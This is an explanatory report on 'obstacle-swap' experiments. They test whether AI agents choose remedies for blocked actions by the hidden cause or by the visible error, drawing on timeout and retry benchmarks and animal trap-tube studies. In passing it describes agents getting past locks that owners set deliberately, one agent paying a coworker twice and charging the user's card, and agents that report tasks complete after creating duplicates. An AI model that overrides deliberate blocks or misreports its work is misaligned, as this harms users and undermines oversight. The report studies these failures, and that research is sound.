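# Obstacle-swap tests of whether AI agents respond to a block's cause or to its symptoms

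## What an obstacle-swap test compares

An obstacle-swap test is an experiment on how an AI agent behaves when something blocks its work. The experimenter changes either the cause of the block or its visible symptoms, keeps the other the same, and records which changes make the agent act differently.

Suppose an agent tries to save an update to a sales report and gets the error "permission denied". The agent may have created the file itself an hour earlier and left it read-only by mistake, in which case it should correct the setting and save. Or the report's owner may have locked it on purpose, perhaps because the auditors already have the figures. The agent should then leave the file alone and ask the owner, even though the command that corrects a wrong setting would often remove the lock too. Or the file's settings may be correct, but the file server has lost contact with the user directory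 and is rejecting every write. Changing the settings won't fix that, and it can leave the file open to the wrong people once the server recovers. The agent should wait, try again, and report the fault if it lasts.

In this report, a *block* is a failure that stops the agent from reaching its goal by its current route. The *symptom* is what the agent sees of the block, which may be an error message, no response or a wrong value. The *remedy* is what the agent finally does about the block, which may be retrying, repairing, taking another route, asking or stopping. The *cause* is the hidden fact that produces the symptom and determines which remedy works or is permitted.

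The agents here are mostly language models, programs trained to continue text, with tools attached such as a command line or a file editor. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and appends the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation before writing its next call. A failure therefore reaches the model only as text. Woo and colleagues also match kinds of error to actions: the model should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct the call when the message names a bad value, and stop and tell the user when permission is denied.

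Stopping is a prudent default for permission denials. It suits the owner's lock, but not the file whose permissions the agent itself set wrongly. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, built a "missing permission" failure that the agent repairs by logging in again, so an agent that stops there fails the trial. Two careful studies thus score the same kind of error in opposite ways, and neither is mistaken, because the symptom alone doesn't determine the right response.

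To get from symptom to cause, an agent can use a *discriminating probe*, an action whose result differs according to which cause is present. The idea is the ordinary one of a decisive experiment; Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, define it in these terms for simulated gene networks, where two different faults can give the same readings. With the sales report, the agent could try to write a scratch file to the same storage. If the server is at fault the scratch file fails too. If it succeeds, the agent still has to tell its own mistake from the owner's lock, and a listing of the file's owner may be enough for that. It won't be if the agent works under the owner's account. Then the evidence lies in the agent's own record of earlier commands, or in a note from the owner. (For a write that times out, one can prove that no agent does reliably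 well without a probe.)

Experimenters usually use *fault injection*, which means deliberately making a tool or service fail at a chosen point and observing the response. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark in which each task has a profile specifying which tool fails and exactly what it returns, so every model is tested on the same fault. The same "404" code can stand for a fault that clears on the next call or for one that never clears.

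Deliberate restrictions can also look like breakdowns. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents under security policies of the kind companies impose, such as read-only system directories and limited network access, without telling the agents. Each limit appeared to the agents only as an ordinary runtime failure. Under the strictest policy, 82 of the 89 tasks still had a permitted solution and seven had none. Some agents retried, some found another route and some gave up, but the failure itself did not show which response was sensible.

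### The four cells

There are two simple explanations for how an agent responds to a block. The agent may have a *fixed repertoire* of learned responses, each triggered by a surface cue, so that "permission denied", for example, triggers the command that changes file permissions. Or it may carry out a *goal-sensitive search*, choosing actions by their expected effect on the goal, given what it has learned about the situation.

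William James drew this contrast long before computers existed, in a passage that appears in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. He compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. The filings' path is fixed, so if a card blocks them, they press against it indefinitely. Romeo's end is fixed instead, so when a wall separates him from Juliet, he climbs it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes a similar idea by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. A rock can block a pipe as effectively as an engineer can, but it would not adapt if the pipe were widened, so it is not an agent. The paper's worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the squares are icy, and with probability 0.25 it slides the opposite way. The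 cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. A mouse that goes right purely out of habit would also have had a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese before the change, so watching it in the original grid could not have revealed the habit.

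An obstacle-swap test changes a block and compares pairs of trials. The two trials in a pair can have the same symptom or different symptoms, and the same cause or different causes.

| Pair of trials | Example | A fixed repertoire predicts | A goal-sensitive search predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same symptom, same cause | "Permission denied" twice, both times from the agent's own wrong setting | Same remedy | Same remedy |
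| Same symptom, different causes (*symptom-fixed swap*) | "Permission denied" from the wrong setting, then from the storage fault | Same remedy | Different remedies |
| Different symptoms, same cause (*cause-fixed swap*) | The wrong setting, once with "permission denied" and once with "could not save" | Different remedies, if the two messages trigger different responses | Same remedy |
| Different symptoms, different causes | "Permission denied" from the wrong setting, "server unavailable" from the storage fault | Different remedies | Different remedies |

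Only the two swaps, in which either the cause or the symptom changes but not both, can distinguish an agent that responds to causes from one that responds to symptoms. When both change together, an agent that has memorised which remedy goes with which message scores as well as one that investigates, and many ordinary benchmark tasks are of this sort. Pairs in which nothing changes are still worth running, because a language model can act differently on two identical trials. If these pairs end in different remedies 10% of the time, and pairs in which only the cause changes do so 70% of the time, the change of cause accounts for the extra 60 percentage points.

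The predictions are about the final remedy. In a symptom-fixed swap, a searching agent that has seen only "permission denied" has no reason to act differently in the two trials, so its first action, ideally a probe, should be the same in both.

An agent may correctly work out that the owner locked the file and unlock it anyway, because its only goal is a saved report. Its remedy is then the same as for its own wrong setting, so by the table above it appears to act out of habit. A swap between the wrong setting and the storage fault tests diagnosis, while a swap between the wrong setting and the lock also tests whether the agent respects the owner's decision. To distinguish poor diagnosis from disregard for the owner's decision, an experimenter has to look at what the agent found out before it acted.

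The behaviour of real agents also fits a mix of the two accounts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model agent solved every grid puzzle in which it needed a key to open a door. But when the same agent had two equally short paths, one of them with a useless key on it, the key influenced its choice. A repertoire can also be large. If an agent has learned to list a file's settings after every "permission denied", and has a stock response to each possible listing, it will pass a symptom-fixed swap without doing anything we would call search. More trials of the same kind would not help distinguish this from search, but a cause that the agent is unlikely to have practised on might.

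### Why both swaps

The symptom-fixed swap may not be enough on its own. It relies on the argument that if the cause changes and the remedy does not, the agent must be reacting to the symptom. Psychologists who study habits in animals relied on an argument of this form for decades. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard tests. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the reward less desirable. In contingency degradation, the experimenter changes the link between response and reward so that responding prevents the reward. Behaviour that continues despite these changes counts as habit.

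Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, object that an animal may also carry on because it is confused or because its goal-directed control is impaired. Failure to adapt is a null result, and they wanted positive evidence that the cue controlled the behaviour. They trained 20 rats with two combinations of light and sound, each of which signalled that a different lever would deliver the same sugar pellet. Half the rats then learned to associate the pellets with nausea. In a test without rewards, these rats pressed about as much as the others, so the pellet's lost value had no detectable effect. They also still favoured whichever lever went with the current signal, which confusion would not explain.

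The cause-fixed swap provides the corresponding evidence for an AI agent. If the agent keeps the same remedy when the cause changes, but switches remedies when only the wording of the error changes, confusion is a much less likely explanation. The parallel with devaluation is loose in one respect, because devaluation changes what the animal wants, whereas swapping causes changes which action achieves the goal. Contingency degradation is a closer parallel.

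An agent that gets round a block may be pursuing a goal or following a habit, and success alone does not show which. The difference matters when conditions change, because a habit misfires when a familiar message has an unfamiliar cause. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,184 annotated failed runs by command-line coding agents using 2025 models, describes an agent that met the error "sudo: not found". The sudo program was missing, but the agent took the error for a lack of permission and built the required shared directory in the wrong place. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem once it was past the point of recovery, and those repairs took up 39% of all wasted steps. An agent that searches for a way to reach its goal copes better with surprises, but it can also get past obstacles that people put there deliberately. One motive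 Kenton and colleagues give for their theory is that goal-directed behaviour can become pathological outside the conditions its designers anticipated. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, test for something close to this with a read-only file that the task requires the agent to change.

### What a fair test needs

A pair of trials in the right row of the table is informative only if the causes call for different remedies and the experimenter decides beforehand which remedy is right for each cause. The experimenter must also decide whether a needless question counts as an error. An agent that asks the user about every "permission denied" will never bypass a deliberate block, but it will also never fix its own mistakes unaided. Unless the scoring accounts for needless questions, this agent will appear to diagnose causes well.

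The wrong remedy must also carry a penalty. Otherwise, an agent can try every response it has until one succeeds, and the success rate will not show this. Success rates can also hide large increases in cost. In the experiments of Davidovich and colleagues, the model Grok 4.5 lost the least success under the strictest policy, 7.1 percentage points, but its average cost per task rose by 167.3%. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a theoretical version of the problem. Under a purely behavioural definition, a mouse that cannot influence whether it gets cheese counts as pursuing cheese whatever it does, since no action is better than another. Similarly, if no remedy can affect a block, no response is better than another unless the scoring gives credit for stopping early.

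The agent also needs access to a clue about what is blocking it. Kenton and colleagues include this condition in their definition, where the mouse adapts only if it is aware that the cheese has moved. They add that a trained policy that no longer learns will generally not adapt at all. A language model's weights do not change during a trial either, so any adaptation has to come from what it reads during the trial. In one of Xu and Wu's failures, the service kept the agent's session open but rejected one tool until the agent logged in again. The five models they tested recovered in 0% of trials when the message was only "Operation failed." and in 53% when it named the login tool. The 0% result is weak evidence that the models tend to give up, since nothing they could see pointed to a login.

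Experiments on people have had the same problem. In several studies, participants ate one snack until they were full, but many kept pressing the key that earned it. Some researchers interpreted this as habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the snack had never lost its appeal for these participants, since they could keep it for later. They used money instead of food, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of their 107 participants behaved in a goal-directed way. Habit-like behaviour was more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well and those who had misunderstood the instructions.

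It also helps to check that the agent can carry out the remedy once it knows the cause. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, did this with 200 tasks in which the tools misbehaved but the answer could always still be reached. When an agent failed, they told it what was wrong with the tools, and accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points across five models. Ten extra rounds without that information added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Most of the failures therefore came from not knowing the cause, but without this check an experimenter could easily have attributed them to poor execution.

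Finally, the prompt and error text should not contain accidental hints. A hint can reveal the cause, as a file called "locked_by_owner" would, or push the agent towards a particular remedy. Xu and Wu measured the effect of such a push. When the error message reported only an expired login, agents recovered 82% of the time, using a login tool they already had. Xu and Wu then added one sentence from a real server's error text, an instruction to run a terminal command. The agents had no terminal, and recovery fell to 45%, although the cause and the available repair were unchanged. A cause-fixed swap is meant to measure this sensitivity, but in a symptom-fixed swap, adding such a sentence to only one trial would ruin the comparison. Tian and colleagues searched their prompts, tool descriptions and error messages for leaked answers, which is good practice, but a swap test also needs a search for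 leaked causes.

The design has no established name, so "obstacle swap" is a descriptive label. Few studies fill all four cells. Xu and Wu come close, using the same "Operation failed." message for seven types of failure and six different texts for each failure. Even there, the symptom is not quite constant, because the agent also sees its own call. If it asked for "40 gallons" where the tool required a plain number, it can see the mistake whatever the error message. For failures of that sort, recovery under every other text stayed within four points of recovery under "Operation failed." The wording made a large difference only for expired logins, missing permissions and rate limits, where the agent's own call showed no sign of the problem.

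## A timeout after a write: was the request lost, or only the reply?

An agent working through a support queue tries to add a comment to a customer's ticket, but the call times out. The ticket system emails every new comment to the customer. The network may have dropped the request, in which case the ticket has no new comment and the agent should send it again. Or the system may have added the comment and sent the email, and the network dropped only the reply. In that case the agent should move on, because sending the comment again would email the customer twice.

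A timeout after a write makes a very clean symptom-fixed swap. The symptom is silence, which an experimenter can make identical in both trials, and the two causes call for opposite remedies. Li (2026) points out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that engineers of distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines cooperate over a network, have long treated this ambiguity as fundamental.

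### Identical inputs, identical first responses

Let *h* be the text the model reads before its next action, which here ends with the timeout. The agent's policy π gives each possible action *a* a probability π(*a* | *h*), so two trials with the same *h* have the same probabilities. Because models sample their output at random, the agent may resend in one trial and not in the other, but over many trials with the same *h* it will resend equally often whether the request or only the reply was lost. A more capable model has the same limit, because the hidden cause is not among its inputs.

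Suppose the agent cannot check whether its comment arrived. It resends the comment with probability *r* and otherwise carries on as though it had arrived. It then creates a duplicate in a fraction *r* of the lost-reply trials and leaves the comment missing in a fraction 1 − *r* of the lost-request trials, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. Resending more often leaves fewer comments missing but creates more duplicates. Only an observation that differs between the two cases, such as opening the ticket and looking for the comment, can lower the total.

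The same reasoning applies to later steps. As long as the agent gets the same results in both trials, its actions have the same probabilities in both, so its behaviour can depend on the cause only after a result differs. Li calls two hidden outcomes *observation-equivalent* when they give the same response with the same probability and every read gives the same result until the write's effect becomes visible.

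Decision theorists call this a partially observable decision problem. The agent cannot see the state of the world, but each action returns an observation that may depend on it. The agent's best action depends on its belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states. If 30% of a service's timeouts happen after the write has taken effect, the agent should start with a belief of 0.3 that the comment is there. A perfectly reliable check of the ticket moves that belief to 0 or 1. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses this framework for agents that must decide when to stop gathering information and commit to an answer.

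All this assumes that the inputs are identical. If lost requests timed out after 30 seconds and lost replies after 31, an agent that could see a clock might learn to tell them apart. In LIMBO, Li's simulated environment, the two timeouts have the same bytes and move the simulated clock forward by the same amount. Li also tested whether agents could still tell them apart. The first action after the timeout matched in 87% of 136 pairs of trials that differed only in the cause, and in 82% of 272 pairs of reruns with the same cause. Changing the cause therefore added nothing to the variation already present between runs.

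### When a check is worth its cost

Whether the agent should use the probe depends on how much loss the probe causes and how much it can prevent. Let *q* be the probability that the update took effect, *D* the loss from a duplicate, *M* the loss from a missing update and *c* the loss from using the probe. Take *q* = 0.3, *D* = 20, *M* = 10 and *c* = 1, and assume for now that the probe is always right and that resending causes no loss in itself.

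- Retrying blindly creates a duplicate if the update took effect, so it costs *qD* = 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average.
- Assuming success leaves the update missing if the request never arrived, so it costs (1 − *q*)*M* = 0.7 × 10 = 7.
- Checking first costs 1, and the agent then does the right thing in either case.

Checking wins easily. But if a duplicate costs only 2, because the customer would barely notice a second email, the blind retry costs 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and beats the check. In general, the agent should check when

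*c* < min(*qD*, (1 − *q*)*M*)

and otherwise take the cheaper of the two guesses. The right-hand side is the expected loss from the better guess, and even a perfect check cannot save more than that. With the original costs, checking is best for any *q* between 0.05 and 0.9. With the cheaper duplicate it is best only between 0.5 and 0.9. An agent that is fairly unsure what happened may still be right not to look.

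Checking first can still be worthwhile when the check is unreliable. If the ticket page fails to show an existing comment 10% of the time, the expected loss from checking first is 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6, which is still far below 6. But some checks are worthless even when they are free, because the agent would do the same thing whatever they reported. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that this happens outside a middle range of stakes for an agent deciding whether to rely on a stored memory that may be false.

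For the ticket, too, the check can change the agent's decision only within a range of duplicate costs. Suppose the check is right 90% of the time whether or not the comment is there, with *q* = 0.3 and *M* = 10 as before. If a duplicate costs less than about 2.6, the agent should resend even when the check reports that the comment is there. If it costs more than 210, the agent should hold back even when the check reports that the comment is missing. At a duplicate cost of 2, the check is therefore useless, because the agent should resend whatever the result.

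### Scoring whether the remedy follows the cause

Since the first response cannot separate the two cases, a score has to look at what the agent has done by the end of the trial. A simple one is

*S* = P(agent resends | request lost) − P(agent resends | only the reply lost).

An agent that always retries without checking scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always assumes the write succeeded scores 0 − 0 = 0. An agent that decides by coin toss also scores 0. An agent that always makes a reliable check and acts on the result scores 1, and one that does this in 60% of trials and retries without checking in the rest scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

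When the penalty for a duplicate is 2, the best agent retries blindly and scores 0, so the score measures diagnosis only where checking first works better than retrying blindly. It is also a poor measure when the agent can make a retry harmless. Many services accept an *idempotency key*, a label that the client attaches to a write so that the service carries out at most one request with that label. An agent that attached a key to its first attempt can resend with the same key whether the request or only the reply was lost, so the two causes no longer call for different remedies. The swap therefore needs a write without such protection.

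### Xu's experiment on recovery software

To calculate the score, an experimenter needs an independent record of what happened at the service and an agent that makes the choice itself. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) has such a record, but it tests a runtime, the software that carries out a model's tool calls, so no agent makes the choice.

Xu made the runtime fail in ten ways. Some faults occurred before the external change, such as a crash after the runtime had reserved an action. Others occurred after the change, such as a lost reply or a crash before the runtime had recorded the action as complete. A separate log at the target counted the actual changes. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

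The full version of the runtime recorded each action before sending it, gave it a stable identity that the target used to recognise repeats, and queried the target after a failure, a step Xu calls *reconciliation*. In 200 trials that involved a crash after the effect or a repeated request, the full version produced no repeated effects, while each of three simpler versions produced 117. When Xu switched off only reconciliation, there were still no repeated effects, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the effect, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened.

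Reconciliation is a discriminating probe that software carries out. Without it, the runtime could safely repeat an action but could not find out what had happened to the first attempt. Preventing duplicates is not enough when the next step depends on that outcome, for example when the agent has to tell the customer whether the comment was posted.

Xu could not confirm that the fault had fired in the first set of lost-reply trials, so Xu ran another set that recorded it. In that set, each simpler version repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version never did. The simpler versions repeated every appended alert and every ticket update, but never a change of case status, because the target accepted a status change only from the expected previous status and so rejected the second request. An experimenter who tested only status changes would wrongly conclude that blind retries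 are safe.

These results don't measure a model's judgement, because no model ran during the trials. Xu collected 96 model responses to 24 cases beforehand and replayed them in every version of the runtime, so no model saw a timeout or decided what to do about one. The difference between 0 and 117 comes from the runtime's code. With only 24 cases, the 7,513 trials also cover far fewer than 7,513 independent situations.

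Other recovery studies also leave the decision to software. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested two small Llama models on business tasks in which the service made a change but its reply was lost. In one arm the software resent the call up to three times after any error, and 53.33% of trials ended with duplicate effects. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a software wrapper that checks before it retries reduced duplicates. Both results help engineers, but a swap test of the model must leave the timeout for the model to handle. When Li had software automatically retry four models' calls, the share of trials in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the software had already created the duplicate by the time the model saw a result.

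### Models that choose for themselves

In LIMBO's main experiment, the model makes the decision. Li gave nine models tasks in simulated services, such as billing customers, opening tickets and announcing releases. The models could read records, wait, or ask a human operator, and a ledger recorded every effect. Li credits the idea of matched pairs to Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which found that five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key.

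Li's stronger models did much better. When only the reply was lost, the six frontier models created duplicates in 0.5% of trials, compared with 18% for two weaker models. When the request was lost, the frontier models completed between 98% and 100% of the tasks, which they could do only by sending it again. These results imply a difference score close to 1. The figure is approximate because some of the simulated services accept keys, and an agent that blindly resends with its original key after a lost reply leaves no duplicate in the ledger. In one of Li's traces, Claude Opus 5.5 did this with a social media post. Most of the writes had no key available, and for those the frontier models usually read the records before acting.

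LIMBO also includes a cause-fixed swap. In some trials the service carried out the write and then returned "HTTP 500", a general server error, instead of timing out. The cause was the same as with a lost reply, and the same check would have revealed it. Yet duplicates rose from 0.5% to 8% among the frontier models and from 18% to 47% among the two weaker ones. The agents may have learned to associate "error 500" with "failed, so try again", or they may have reasonably believed that a server that reports an error is less likely to have completed the write. By the rule above, an agent with our original costs should retry blindly if it puts *q* below 0.05. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to tell the agent how often each kind of error follows a completed write.

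The models' caution also depended partly on the instructions. Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, the duplicate rate on faults that a check could resolve rose from 29% to 51% among the weaker models, but only from 4% to 7% among the frontier ones.

Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, found less consistent behaviour. They added a 500 error to tasks in simulated phone apps, returning the same error whether or not the write had taken effect. One task was to pay eight coworkers $200 each and then email them. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned the error. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 looked up its payments, found the $200 and paid the other seven. In another, it started again from Alex before checking, and paid Alex twice. The extra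 payment emptied the account, so the agent charged the last coworker's $200 to the user's card. Both runs passed the task's own grading, which checked who had received money and the size of each payment, but not how many payments each person had received.

A single trial of either kind would have been misleading about this model, so the score compares rates. In Lia and Roy Dipta's tests, agents running on 16 models mishandled the error in 49.7% of runs on average, either by repeating a completed write or by failing to repeat a lost one. This rate overstates the harm, because only 41.3% of the mishandled runs produced a duplicate effect, and in 51.2% the app refused the repeat. The effect on success varied even among the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of the tasks without the error and 96.2% with it, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92.5% to 79.1%. The weaker Qwen3.5 27B fell from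 48.0% to 28.9%.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) base the method in *RetryBench* on the identical-inputs argument. A model that has seen only the timeout must decide the same way whatever the cause, so they record a single decision and work out what it would lead to in every hidden situation that fits the evidence. This separates justified retries from lucky ones. If the original request failed, an unprotected retry produces the right final state, and an ordinary test would count it as a success. *RetryBench* counts it as unsupported, because the same decision would have created a duplicate if the request had arrived.

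In Liu and colleagues' main study, the agent could not investigate further, but it could retry safely with the key from its first attempt. With only that key in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna used it in 40 of 40 decisions. When they added a second, invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid one in only 10 of 40, compared with 39 of 40 when the same invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string". The cause, the rules and the safe remedy were the same throughout, so Luna was responding to the label. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. All three models ran with reasoning switched off, and Luna might do better with it on.

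### A request that is still on its way

A request can also be delayed, rather than delivered or lost. An agent can then check carefully, find nothing, resend, and still create a duplicate when the first request arrives.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem by applying the identical-inputs argument to a series of checks. Suppose a policy relies on checks and always completes the task within some time *T* when the request is lost. To do so, it must resend before *T*. If the original request is instead slow and arrives after *T*, every check until then gives the same result as if the request were lost. The policy therefore resends in this case too, and the write happens twice when the original arrives. If the records also take time to show new entries, the delay needs to be longer by that amount.

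Frontier models created duplicates in 56% of Li's trials in which the request was delayed by 90 seconds. Some agents waited before resending, but all 123 that waited at least a minute still created a duplicate. Nearly all of these 123 were using records that update with a lag. They waited for the documented lag, counting from the error, but they needed to wait for the original request to arrive and then for the records to update.

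In the earlier calculation, the agent's check missed an existing comment 10% of the time. For a request still on its way, the miss rate is close to 100%, so checking adds work without preventing a duplicate. The frontier models seldom allowed for this. In trials where the write had completed or was delayed, they created duplicates 28% of the time when the records were up to date and 13% of the time when there were no records. Without records, they asked the human operator 87% of the time. Being able to check led to more duplicates because the models trusted the check even when it couldn't distinguish a delayed request from a lost one.

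A safety layer can encourage this trust. Li tested one that told the model the layer would run a check before any identical retry. With the layer in place, GPT-6 Sol turned to the operator less often, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

Waiting works if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, the write took effect exactly once in 99% of trials when software waited 120 seconds before checking. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, that fell to 84%, even with an hour's wait. Idempotency keys worked better and took much less time. When Li let every service accept them, agents attached keys in 98% of trials, and duplicates across all the faults fell from 28% to 4%.

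A late request can do damage even when it creates no duplicate. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) describes an agent that sets a value to 10, gets no answer, and successfully retries. It then sets the value to 20 as its next step. If the first request arrives at this point, the value goes back to 10. A test that counts objects would miss the error because there is still only one value. In another case from the paper, a delayed write briefly emptied a file that the retry had already saved correctly, then filled it again, so a test that checked only the final file would miss the temporary loss.

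Someone reading only the agents' own reports would have missed most of these problems. In 90% of the LIMBO trials with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Could a learned routine pass the test?

An agent can score 1 without any goal-sensitive search, just as an agent with a stock response to every file listing could pass the "permission denied" test. Here, the agent could have learned a routine of reading the record after a timeout and resending the request only if the change is missing. It is common engineering knowledge that a timeout does not mean failure, so models have very probably seen this in training.

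One way to distinguish the routine from a search is to vary the penalties. The routine checks every time, whereas a search should stop checking when a check no longer reduces the total expected penalty. The table applies the earlier rule to several cases. Unless the first column gives other values, *q* = 0.3 and the penalties are 20 for a duplicate, 10 for a missing update and 1 for a check.

| Case | Retry blindly | Assume success | Check first | Best choice |
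|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6 | 7 | 1 | Check |
| Duplicate costs 2 | 0.6 | 7 | 1 | Retry |
| Duplicate costs 2, *q* = 0.6 | 1.2 | 4 | 1 | Check |
| Check costs 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Retry |
| *q* = 0.95 | 19 | 0.5 | 1 | Assume success |

Changing the stakes is a useful test only if it also changes the best choice. Li found that agents repeated an irreversible write, such as an email, without checking in 9.6% of ambiguous cases, and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Li rightly sees no sign that the models were sensitive to the stakes, but a searching agent might behave the same way, because if a check takes almost no effort, it is worth doing for both kinds of write.

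Ding and colleagues did vary the penalties enough. Their agent, the small model Qwen3-8B, had to load a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format or run its code on a guess, and the relative penalties for the two varied. The model always tested before running any code, whatever the penalties, which is the fixed routine that the objection describes. It still did so after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, even though the training included all the penalty ratios and rewarded the agent for keeping penalties low.

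The same model behaved differently when Ding and colleagues put estimated probabilities for each format into its prompt. It sometimes guessed first, and did so more often when running code carried a relatively small penalty. So a model that follows a fixed routine in one setting may be able to weigh penalties in another. In a simpler game, the model had to find a prize in one of three boxes, and each look inside a box reduced the prize. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it knew the probabilities and in 23% when it did not. Without the probabilities, the model could not have worked out the best strategy, so the 23% is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it may seem.

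In Chu and Huang's *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models work with unreliable partners and can pay to test a partner's work first. The prompt states the costs and the rules, so both the model and the researchers can calculate exactly what each test is worth. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios and skipping it in 32. Of those 32, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought a needless test in 26 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected loss by 0.046.

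GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception. It skipped that test and made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the full benchmark's 324 scenarios, which a blanket habit of checking cannot explain. But in LIMBO, the same model created duplicates in 65% of delayed-request trials. One of many differences between the two tasks is that Chu and Huang's prompts describe how things can go wrong, whereas in LIMBO the agent has to think of the delayed request for itself. A model may be good at weighing the possibilities it considers and still fail to consider one.

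Needless checking is also weaker evidence of a routine than it appears, because a failure to adapt can have several explanations, as Turner and Balleine objected in their discussion of animal habits. The model may have made an arithmetic mistake, or training may have taught it to treat errors as worse than the prompt specifies. Always checking is a sensible policy when the penalty for a check is small. If a perfect check carries a penalty of 1, always checking does at most 1 worse than the best choice.

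An agent might also adjust its checking to the costs without searching. It might have learned a longer routine, such as "if duplicates do little harm, just retry". The second and third rows of the table test for this. A duplicate costs 2 in both, but the best choice is to retry in one and to check in the other, because the probability has changed. More such combinations, with numbers the agent is unlikely to have practised on, would rule out routines that rely on a single number. A routine that still passed would have to compare *qD* and (1 − *q*)*M* with *c*, as a goal-sensitive search does. Neither Li, Lia and Roy Dipta nor Liu and colleagues gave their agents stated costs and varied them across the point where checking stops being worthwhile. Their results show that many current models check before they resend, but not whether those models would stop checking when it was no longer worthwhile.

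## The trap-tube experiments with animals

Long before language models existed, psychologists who study animals wanted to know whether an animal that had learned a useful precaution would drop it once it had no purpose. Their best-known apparatus is the *trap-tube*, a clear horizontal tube with food inside, out of the animal's reach. A hole in the floor, halfway along, opens into a small trap, and the animal has a stick for pushing the food out. If it inserts the stick at the end farther from the food, it pushes the food away from the hole and out of the tube. If it inserts the stick at the nearer end, it pushes the food into the trap, where it can't get it.

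Unlike an agent facing a timeout, the animal can see from the start that the hole is the problem. But observers can't directly tell whether it treats the hole as something that food falls into or only as a cue to use the other end.

In *Lack of Comprehension of Cause-Effect Relations in Tool-Using Capuchin Monkeys*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave the trap tube to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. After 140 trials each, three were still choosing ends at random. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of its last 60 trials.

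Experimenters test what an animal like Rb has learned by rotating the tube so that the trap sticks up from the roof. The trap looks much the same, but food can't fall upwards, so either end is safe. They reasoned that an animal that understood the trap would stop avoiding it, and that one that kept avoiding it must be following a rule about holes. Rb kept avoiding it, and so did Megan, the only one of four chimpanzees to solve the tube in the experiments in Daniel Povinelli's *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000). Megan pushed the food away from the harmless trap on 39 of 40 trials.

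### People avoid harmless holes too

Adult humans do much the same. Ten undergraduates tried the task with plastic tubes and chocolates, and they avoided the working trap in all 50 trials where it could be avoided. When the traps were upside down and the chocolate lay nearer one end, they still pushed it away from the trap in 36 of 40 trials. If the argument above were right, this would mean that the students did not understand holes.

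They pushed from the end farther from the chocolate because that moved it the shorter distance, and they did so in 16 of 20 trials even when the tube had no trap. When the chocolate lay exactly in the middle of a tube with harmless traps, they chose each end equally often. Megan's trap was in the middle of the tube, so the food always started nearer one end, and the shortest push also moved it away from the trap. She may have chosen that push to save effort.

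Caution can also lead a subject to avoid a harmless hole. Povinelli used a *trap-table*, on which a chimpanzee chooses between two rakes, one that drags its food into a hole and one that drags it over a painted patch. Only one of six chimpanzees consistently chose the rake that would deliver the food. When Povinelli put the hole where it could do no harm, the chimpanzees showed no significant preference. Nineteen undergraduates saw drawings of two such layouts. Fifteen chose the side without a hole in one layout and 16 did so in the other, mostly explaining that the food was less likely to get lost that way. A test that took indifference to a harmless hole as the sign of understanding would therefore rank the chimpanzees above the students.

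An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole, and doing so protects it if it has misjudged the hole. The animal is like an agent that checks every record because checking takes little effort. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, add that the opposite result isn't much more informative, because an animal that returns to choosing at random may understand the trap, or it may have learned a cue so specific that the inverted trap no longer matches it.

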